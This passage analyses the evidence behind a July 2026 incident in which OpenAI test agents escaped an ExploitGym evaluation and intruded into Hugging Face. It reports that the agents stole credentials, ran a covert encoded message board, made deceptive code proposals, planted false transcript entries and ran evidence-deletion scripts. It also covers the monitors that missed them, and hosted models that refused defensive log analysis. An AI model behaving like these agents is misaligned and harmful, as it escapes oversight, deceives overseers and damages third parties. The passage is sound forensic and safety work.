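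The agent also had administrator rights on the machine the log came from, so it could have changed or deleted entries, and its work on the last day included cleaning up. Comparing the log with Hugging Face's own logs is a good check on actions that reached the company, because the agent would have had to alter both sets of records consistently. The comparison is much less useful for 9 and 10 July, when the agent was mostly working elsewhere. Those two days account for 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, and for most of them the launchpad's log was the only record Hugging Face had.

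Without that log, Hugging Face would still have known from its own records that it had suffered a serious intrusion. Those records would have shown the malicious dataset, the processing jobs, the use of stolen credentials and the movement between clusters. Hugging Face would also have had the public datasets in which the agent left messages, though perhaps not the key to read them. It would have lacked most of the first two days of activity, including how the agent set up its base. It would also have lacked many of the commands behind the events it could see, and the failed attempts that never reached its systems.

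The agent's purpose would also have been harder to work out. The names of the five datasets suggested a link to a cybersecurity benchmark, but a human thief might have wanted the same files. OpenAI had its own records of the test, but Hugging Face had no reason to ask for them before it knew whose agent it was.

Luck played a large part in the log's survival. The agent worked through short-lived environments that each started empty, so it had to rebuild its tools every time. If its log had disappeared with one of those environments, there would have been nothing to recover. ZenML reports that Hugging Face had the launchpad shut down with the hosting company's help. A team that did this before copying the log might have destroyed its best evidence.

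### The models that refused and the one that did the work

Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. A language model that sorts security alerts connected several weak signals and flagged the compromise. The system then failed to rate the alert as severe enough to page the staff on duty, so the company lost time over a weekend.

Staff first tried to analyse the log with models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests. The first notice did not name the models, but the timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. The guardrails could not distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone preparing one. Others have had the same trouble. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media about staying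 on the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

A hosted model has little evidence for distinguishing an incident responder from an attacker who claims to be one. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, which needs less memory. Running it in-house also meant the team didn't have to send the working credentials in the log to another company. GLM-5.2 helped to work out the agent's encoding, decode the payloads and build the browsing interface. Agents running on the model also assembled the timeline, listed the credentials involved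 and separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face says this took hours and estimates that such work would usually take days, but no second team did the same job by hand for comparison. The hours figure also covers only part of the investigation. The first notice came three days after the intrusion ended, the timeline took another eleven days, and Hugging Face corrected it several times after that. Some automation was still unavoidable, because an analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,613 actions would need about 294 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks.

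How much the model's output needed checking depended on the task. Decoding needed little extra checking. The agent's messages carried sequence numbers and checksums, which are short values computed from the contents, so a wrongly assembled message would usually fail these checks, and data decoded with the wrong key would normally not decompress. The team could also compare reconstructed actions with the platform's logs. To test whether the agent had altered published software, the team compared the files' digests, or fingerprints, with the expected values, which required no judgement from a model.

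Sorting decoys from damage has no such built-in test, because the timeline will look normal even if a model wrongly dismisses a real backdoor as benchmark code. In its first notice, Hugging Face gave no error rate for this sorting and did not mention people rechecking a sample. Rebuilding the affected machines was more reliable protection, because it removed any backdoor whether or not the model had recognised it.

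Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, and OpenAI contributed to the timeline, but their involvement was not an independent check of the finished reconstruction. noze listed independent forensic confirmation among the matters still open after 27 July.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

By the time of the first notice, Hugging Face had established how the agent got in and that it had stolen credentials, moved into several internal clusters and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face had also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

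The company was more cautious about the models, datasets and applications that its users publish, saying it had found "no evidence of tampering". The strength of that finding depends on how completely the logs record changes to them. Comparing a package with its expected digest is a stronger test because it checks the package itself, and so would detect a change that nobody had logged.

Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, but neither was right. Hugging Face could not identify the model from the recovered log because the log covered only the agent's activity on the launchpad, while the models were running at OpenAI, and a shell command looks the same whichever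 model wrote it.

Hugging Face was also unsure about the people involved. The notice described an attack that an autonomous system had driven from end to end. On 20 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". The log showed no human operator, which was equally compatible with a criminal who had started the agent and planned to return later and with a laboratory test that had gone wrong. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it later described as an internal prototype.

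### What changed by 27 July

The timeline answered most of these questions and made some of the earlier answers less reassuring.

| Subject | First notice, 16 July | Timeline, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | More than 17,000 events | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters |
| Origin | Unknown | A test at OpenAI |
| Purpose | Not given | Apparently to steal benchmark solutions |
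| Customer data | Assessment unfinished | Five datasets and records of searches |
| Source code and published software | Published software clean | Agent had write access to source code; no unauthorised change found |

The last row shows how a correct statement can mislead readers. The published software was clean on 16 July and still clean on 27 July, but the timeline revealed that the agent had gained permission to change source code and had proposed a change to see how the automatic build system would respond. For this reason, Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that access, modification and publication need separate sentences.

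Dubach also points out that the count of five datasets covers only customer content and doesn't measure how far the agent got inside the company. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agent still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

Hugging Face also reported that its network records ruled out bulk copying of the internal database. These records measure how much data moved and where it went, so they are good evidence that the whole database was not copied, but much weaker evidence that no individual record left, especially when the agent was sending out its results in small pieces through ordinary web services.

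The timeline's account of the agent's purpose is an inference from its actions. The agent looked for benchmark material and reached five datasets that seemed to contain some. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agent made a destructive request to the cloud provider, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. This suggests the agent was finding out what it could do and wasn't trying to cause damage. The setting is better evidence of caution than of harmless intent, though, because a malicious intruder might also use it to avoid being noticed.

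Hugging Face then corrected its timeline. The original version, parts of which survive in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, stated that the five datasets held challenge solutions. The revised version says only that their names and files suggest a connection. Hugging Face also clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agent spent about two and a half of those inside the company's infrastructure.

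Another correction concerned the launchpad. On 29 July a source told Axios that the agent had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. The next day Hugging Face said the benchmark's maintainers had not been involved. An unknown third party had set up the service and labelled it CyberGym. The service had a public access point that the real CyberGym software does not provide.

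## How OpenAI and METR rebuilt the incident from agent transcripts

Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had transcripts of the attacking agents, including their visible reasoning, and used them for a technical report dated 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside study of about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the transcripts, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

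### The warnings before 19 July

The agents communicated through Artifactory, the test environment's package proxy. They first left notes in files there and later wrote messages in folder names. OpenAI has since dated the first note to 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using this message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

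Heavy traffic from the agents then made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user, repositories and plug-ins, which showed that somebody had obtained administrator rights. On 5 July they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They started a new server the next day, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, although one team of responders had correctly identified it from monitoring evidence on 27 June.

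The new server had an empty cache, so the earlier messages disappeared from the live board. OpenAI can date individual messages from May and June to the minute, so some record of them survives. OpenAI does not say whether that record comes from the storage it preserved on 5 July.

### How two companies recognised one incident

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's first notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by access roles associated with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, some using a signing key that earlier agents had left in the cache. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but they had not yet connected this activity with Hugging Face.

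The connection came from a storage account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found a user's leaked credentials for the account and were keeping stolen data and attack files there. Responders identified the account from a file the agents had left on the platform, and preserved the account's contents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and reported them to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

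A matching credential suggests a single intruder but doesn't prove it, because two unrelated intruders can find the same leaked key, and the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The storage account has the same weakness, since its credentials came from a public archive. The hostname is better evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research, which an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use. Coincidence is very unlikely when all three appear in both companies' evidence.

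Each company needed information from the other to make the match. Hugging Face had a hostname but on 16 July did not know whose agent it was dealing with, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials belonged to the same intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The agents' transcripts had described the attack as it took place, but nobody was reading them to look for attacks. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

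### What OpenAI removed and what it kept

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped the compromised machines, installed a clean system on them, and started to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage.

All of this helped shut the agents out, but it could also destroy evidence in the pods' memory and on the machines' disks. Responders could hardly leave everything running while they copied that evidence, because the agents had gained control of a cluster on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets.

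| Evidence | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Artifactory server used until 5 July | Storage preserved |
| Files in the outside storage account | Preserved, then removed from public view |
| Message board used from 8 July | Contents copied on 20 July |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300 supplied to outside researchers |
| Internal model behind most of the attack | Encrypted and kept in restricted storage |
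| Six pods and the reimaged machines | No copy mentioned |

Wijk and colleagues got the date of the message-board copy from OpenAI. OpenAI's list of events also shows that pods and volumes the agents had created were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July. Responders only began stopping the runs 26 minutes later, so the agents may have deleted the pods and volumes themselves.

Locking the model away preserves it but rules out the obvious experiment of running it again under slightly different conditions. Wijk and colleagues had no access to it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers had none either.

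The report ends with a plan that would give future investigators more evidence. OpenAI promises a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and management interfaces, and additional sensors on host machines, which should help show what happens inside a tool call. OpenAI also aims to monitor the visible reasoning of every model connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity.

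The plan gives no retention period for transcripts, host records or container data, and does not require responders to copy a container before shutting it down. OpenAI is developing a way to terminate evaluations automatically when staff do not answer an alert. Unless that system saves the containers first, faster shutdowns could leave less evidence.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and worked with what the company supplied.

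The researchers began the first visit with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 more transcripts and then a full dump of the board's messages, which arrived late on the last day. The dump came from one area of Artifactory's cache, which held about 20 million files and folders. The agents had begun their messages with "zz" because the tool they used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. Selecting only entries with that prefix reduced the 20 million to 1.2 million.

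Most of the 1.2 million entries were still file fragments rather than messages. The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments and stored each one as a separate entry. The final breakdown was as follows.

| Type of entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fragments of 5,855 identified files | 1,048,169 |
| Messages | 70,677 |
| Uncategorised, probably mostly more file fragments | 81,751 |
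| Total beginning with "zz" | 1,200,597 |

The categories contain about 70,300 messages and 5,161 files for 7 to 13 July alone, which fits the published total of more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer.

A filter like this can discard the evidence it was meant to find, so they and an OpenAI researcher also looked at the other 18.8 million entries. They found no sign of deliberate messages. From a random sample, they estimated that over 90% of these entries came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and under 5% looked like ordinary use of the server.

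### Tracing messages to agents

Messages on the board usually carried the sender's name, but the agents chose their own names and anyone could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total.

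Wijk and colleagues therefore searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each message. When they found it, they could attribute the message to one run of one model, whatever name was on it. This showed that most names referred to a single agent throughout.

They also wanted to know who had read each message and what the reader did next. A language model read every transcript and picked out the most important messages the agent wrote and the most important ones it acted on. Matching the two sets produced a map of influence between agents. The map covered about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above the number on the board, probably because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Investigators have to check the board to confirm that a message in a transcript was actually posted.

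The tracing let investigators follow the search for Hugging Face credentials. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had started the board was trying to get a restricted dataset and asked whether anyone had credentials. At about 09:40 on 10 July, agent 38148c found working ones and posted them. Its reasoning mentions having to report to another agent, MARB051, so the investigators think MARB051 had given it the job, but they could not confirm this. Early on 11 July, 38148c found the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method, and hundreds more followed.

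OpenAI instructed the agents to solve ExploitGym tasks using one specified flaw, and no human assigned them Hugging Face as a target. Once on the board, though, the agents took assignments from one another. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had not authorized that agent to assign work, but a record of only each agent's original instructions would leave out the requests from other agents that it was acting on.

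### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave the approximate start and end of each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from points where an agent happened to see the correct time, for instance by running a command that printed the date. They assumed every step between two such points took equally long.

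Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 20 steps later, at 10:10. The method puts the end of the fifth step at 10:02:30. If the third step was a scan that took eight minutes and the other 19 shared the remaining two minutes equally, the fifth step ended at about 10:08:25, almost six minutes later than estimated.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 280 estimates were off by more than that, the worst by about nine hours. The test also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimates are easiest.

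OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The reconstructed times were correct to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which were estimates. This is encouraging, but a method that failed badly about a quarter of the time could still pass a test of ten estimates about once in 20 attempts. The ten estimates also lay between known times, so the check did not test the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where the investigators warn that errors may run to hours.

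OpenAI's own list of events supports the estimates. Wijk and colleagues put the first successful reading of Hugging Face files at around 04:40 on 11 July, and the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 that day. OpenAI lists these events at 04:38 and 16:07. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, so the agreement is not fully independent.

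OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt server to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues have the main board starting at about 23:00. The difference is probably one of definition. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agent behind the board had discovered how to create folders seven hours before it used a folder name to ask for help, so OpenAI's time may well refer to that first test folder.

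Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly affect an account of a five-day campaign, but they can make the wrong agent appear to have been first when several make the same discovery within an hour. The links between messages sometimes show the actual order, since an agent cannot reply to a message before it is posted.

### How much of the activity the transcripts captured

After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts but didn't know what share of the attack they covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding file fragments, and found that 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could find the writers of only three of those 15 in their transcripts, or 20% (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). This very rough estimate suggested that most of the activity was missing.

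OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. The share was low because OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, the company instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript by the two models from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location and the "zz" prefix. These 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, brought the total to about 1,300.

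They tested the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the writer of each message and tried other methods if that failed.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that period | 2 |
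| Found a likely agent but not the tool call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the accompanying text lists 93 full matches, six partial ones and one failure, a total of 100. One partial match must therefore appear twice in the rows. A likely candidate is a message that a background script sent after its agent's transcript had ended, since it fits two of the rows.

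The main result is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100 messages. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* messages, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With *p* = 0.93 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.026. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 98%. This method becomes inaccurate when a share is close to 100%, and an exact binomial calculation gives 86% to 97%. If the true share were only 86%, about one in 40 samples of 100 messages would contain 93 or more full matches.

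Wijk and colleagues conclude that they have "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, which is a fair reading of the 93 out of 100 in their sample. They also believe the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of it. The sample supports this second claim less firmly, because although they found a likely agent for 99 of the 100 messages, the exact confidence interval runs from just under 95% to almost 100%. These figures don't account for mistakes by the AI agent that did the matching.

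The test also measured only messages on the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but some agents also exchanged files on outside services.

Container resets caused some of the losses. A reset returned an agent's container and memory to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. After one reset, an agent was confused by its own earlier messages, which were no longer in its memory. From the timing of the resets, the investigators estimated that resets had erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

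Other transcripts stop too early. The three late messages in the sample appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the corresponding transcripts ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed these agents but did not examine how their transcripts end.

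Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had planted false entries in over 7% of the transcripts, though all the ones they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI's copy of the message board may be incomplete, because agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before the copy was made, and could have deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier but never saw them succeed.

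### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts were several million tokens (word fragments) long. Even at an average of two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed teams of other AI agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI first had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters because they interfered with the analysis, much as the guardrails on hosted models had hindered Hugging Face.

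The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the false entries, which were not found until the third visit.

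Biased judgement is harder to catch than a wrong count. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements often favoured the agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst had been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

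GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Rerunning part of the analysis with another developer's model would have helped expose a bias specific to OpenAI's models, though not one that all current models share.

The AI analysts' work is most trustworthy where a person can easily check it. For example, a person can confirm that a given tool call wrote a given message by reading both. Checking a claim that agents hardly ever thought about deceiving humans would require rereading everything the analyst read, because the claim depends on what the analyst read and did not report.

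### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI likewise describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. Based on the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted the answers. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer, and Hugging Face seemed a promising place to find it.

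GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels and considered the two motives hard to separate.

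The order of events is stronger evidence than the labels. The agents could generate the answers by 9 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so stolen answers would have added little. Some agents may still have wanted examples of legitimate solutions to imitate. The agents' motive affects what OpenAI should repair, because hiding the benchmark's answers better would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

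### The dispute over independence

OpenAI decided what the outside investigation could cover. Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the message boards that agents used during training in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July, when agents took control of a cluster.

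OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resemble ones METR had already published for such investigations, and cover the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to examine the three subjects on which an outside finding could have been most uncomfortable for OpenAI: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how well the company had responded.

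OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than 100. It commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that some of their choices took into account the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, a risk that gives investigators a reason to be gentle even if no company asks them to be.

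Wijk and colleagues nevertheless describe OpenAI as forthcoming and call the arrangement an excellent precedent. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and raised their limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. Readers cannot check this, but the investigators had seen the material, and OpenAI could not make them say it.

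The dispute over data partly supports each view. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of transcripts but said they could proceed without it if they described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing set, saying the broader one would take substantial extra time. It supplied a nearly complete set only after the sampling test showed that about 70% of the activity was missing. The investigators had no power to demand the data, but they could measure what was missing and publish the result. Their published conclusions about the agents' motives and the false entries also differ from OpenAI's.

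Their findings on what the agents did between 8 and 13 July therefore deserve considerable trust. For the weeks before and the days after, the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI. The company hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but they were assisting its lawyers. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents, as well as code snippets and the sample messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. Wijk and colleagues quote dozens of messages but only summarise the prompt, so outsiders still cannot compare what the agents did with the exact wording of their instructions.

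## What outsiders rebuilt from public data

Outsiders didn't need OpenAI's permission to study the traces its agents had left on public websites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept scripts and stolen data on services open to anyone, and some copies were still there after both companies had cleaned up. In *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* (2026), Kane describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in early August to look for remaining traces. Kane had no particular experience in cybersecurity, but after about a day Codex had found some of the agents' malicious dataset settings in a public archive that regularly copied the settings of datasets on Hugging Face.

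Swarm traces, published on 25 September, reports a much larger find. Without access to either company's systems, its eight authors recovered more than 80,000 payloads (scripts and other data that the agents tried to deliver or run). Three are engineers at the start-up Parse, and the other five are security and AI researchers.

### Following the links

The investigation began with a different set of agents. Collusion.wiki, a report published by four researchers on 4 September, described about 18,000 posts that agents had left on an old German software wiki while trading answers to timed research questions. A week later, Parse's engineers learned that agents from this group had tried to use their product in June. The engineers searched URL scanners, services that open a web address to check whether it is safe and often keep the result. One scan listed a dozen addresses from a link shortener,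 a service that replaces long web addresses with short ones.

Each short link led to a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. The fragments, once joined and decoded, formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain of links mentioned OpenAI's internal Artifactory server, through which the agents had escaped. The engineers concluded that they had probably found part of the July attack.

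The team then collected the shortener's links from the period of the attack by scanning millions of addresses, and spent two weeks writing programs to follow the chains. The agents had created almost a million links, about 12 for each recovered payload, and had used hundreds of encoding formats. The most elaborate format had several layers of encoding and compression around an encrypted, signed message whose key was in another chain.

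Data stored this way is easy to lose. If each link had a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a chain of 12 links would have an 89% chance of surviving intact. At 95% per link, that chance would be 54%. If a missing chain held the keys to other chains, those could become unreadable too. The team could not count the payloads that had disappeared, so it is unknown how much of the agents' activity the dataset covers.

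### Working out the dates

About 97% of the payloads have no original timestamp and roughly 2,400 do, according to *OpenAI失控Agent找DeepSeek、Kimi当外援！近百万条作案短链曝光* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. For many of the undated payloads, the researchers estimated a date from clues inside the payload, such as the header of a compressed file, a login token or the build time of a container image.

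Each of these clues dates something slightly different. A compressed file's header may contain the time of compression, according to the clock of the machine that compressed it. A login token often includes its issue and expiry times. Suppose a script contains a token issued at 09:00 on 11 July and valid for one hour. Nobody can have finished that script before 09:00, because the token did not exist. If the token was accepted, the script ran before 10:00, but an agent could have posted the script at noon with an expired token in it. Clues like these can often place a script on a particular day. They are much less useful for deciding which of two scripts from the same hour came first, and they don't establish that anyone ran either of them.

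### What the scripts can show

About 80% of the material consists of requests that agents sent, without the server's reply. Readers can see what an agent tried to do, but for most requests they can't tell whether it worked, and nobody knows how many other requests are missing. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, therefore goes too far in calling the swarm's activity "fully traceable through public records".

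The requests are better evidence of what the agents were looking for. The agents wrote 27 search queries for Hugging Face's internal staff Slack, using terms such as "exploitgym" and "agent-scorer". Neither company had disclosed these searches. Someone looking for data to sell would more likely have searched for passwords or customers.

The queries also provide evidence about the agents' motives, which are disputed. A search for "agent-scorer" supports Wijk and colleagues' view that most agents were mainly after the automated scorer, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI analyst's reading of the transcripts. The support is modest because a search for the benchmark's name would fit an agent looking for solutions equally well.

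It is less clear whether the searches succeeded. Swarm traces states that the agents accessed Slack, while 听雨 writes that they tried to search it. A query alone is evidence only of an attempt. To establish access, an investigator would need Slack's reply or an entry in Hugging Face's logs.

Agents also tried to ask other developers' language models, through Hugging Face, whether their attack plans would meet the benchmark's requirements. They sent the plans to versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. If the requests arrived, whoever ran the models received a description of the plan in the agent's own words, and may have logged it with the model's answer, which is missing from the public data. An investigator would probably have to find the scripts first to know to ask those operators for their logs.

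Other scripts tried to delete evidence of the attack. Investigators can check the places these scripts targeted for missing records, even if nobody knows whether the scripts worked. The scripts also make an empty log in those places harder to interpret, because the agents may have done nothing there or may have erased the record.

### Testing the attribution

The researchers acknowledge they cannot confirm that every item came from OpenAI's agents. The network-scanning program from the first chain is one of the items with better evidence of that origin.

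| Feature | Why it points to the agents | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The program scans Hugging Face's internal network | The agents were inside that network in July | Another intruder or a security tester might want the same information |
| Its links come from the period of the attack | The agents were active then | Many unrelated people were using the shortener |
| Another chain in the same format mentions OpenAI's Artifactory server | One author probably made both | Somebody who found one chain could copy the format |
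| Hugging Face says the payloads match those in its own investigation | Private records connect them to the intrusion | A second intruder might have been in the same systems |

Hugging Face's confirmation is by far the strongest of these, because a copyist could have seen everything else. Even the address of the Artifactory server had become public, since the agents included it in one of the dataset settings that Kane found. It is very unlikely that a second intruder broke in during the same few days and stored tools in the same unusual way. But Hugging Face confirmed the payloads as a group, so a few of the 80,000 items could be unrelated.

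Timing can also help rule out someone copying published details. Kane found a dataset with three settings whose names matched those in Hugging Face's timeline. Someone uploaded it at 11:30 on 11 July, 16 days before Hugging Face published the names. The upload time also fits the attack, because Kane links these settings to the stage when the agents could read files on Hugging Face's machines. The upload came between the first such read and the first command in OpenAI's published timeline.

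A similar method of attack is much weaker evidence. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a follow-up to Kane's post, reports that a human security researcher had been experimenting on Hugging Face with the same kind of flaw. The agents may have learned from those experiments, or an investigator could mistake the researcher's files for theirs. The follow-up also identified three accounts that the attackers had probably used, in addition to the two already known. The attacks from the two groups of accounts were written differently, which could mean two attackers or one that changed its approach. The follow-up warns that its conclusions about attribution and motive are less well supported than the rest.

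This evidence does not show which of the roughly 700 agents wrote a given payload. A valid signature would show that the sender held a particular key, but several agents could share that key. OpenAI could search its transcripts for the tool calls that wrote the 80,000 payloads, as Wijk and colleagues did for the board's messages, but outsiders do not have the transcripts.

The agents on the German wiki are even harder to attribute. Microlink (2026) points out in *How OpenAI agents used Microlink to escape a GET-only sandbox* that the case for linking them to OpenAI rests on the agents' own statements about who they were. eChai's *Wrong Gone AI AI*, which summarises a post by Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the researchers who found the agents judged them to be a separate swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

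Volunteers later searched the web for the odd names these agents gave themselves and for phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Names and phrases are good leads, but anyone has been able to copy them from the published data since 4 September, so a post that a site reliably dates to June is better evidence than an undated one.

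### Why the copies survived

Copies that an agent has placed on another company's website remain after an operator deletes the container. That company has its own rules about deletion, and a link shortener has good reason to keep old links working. In this case, the links still worked more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of addresses, so it could not have asked for their removal.

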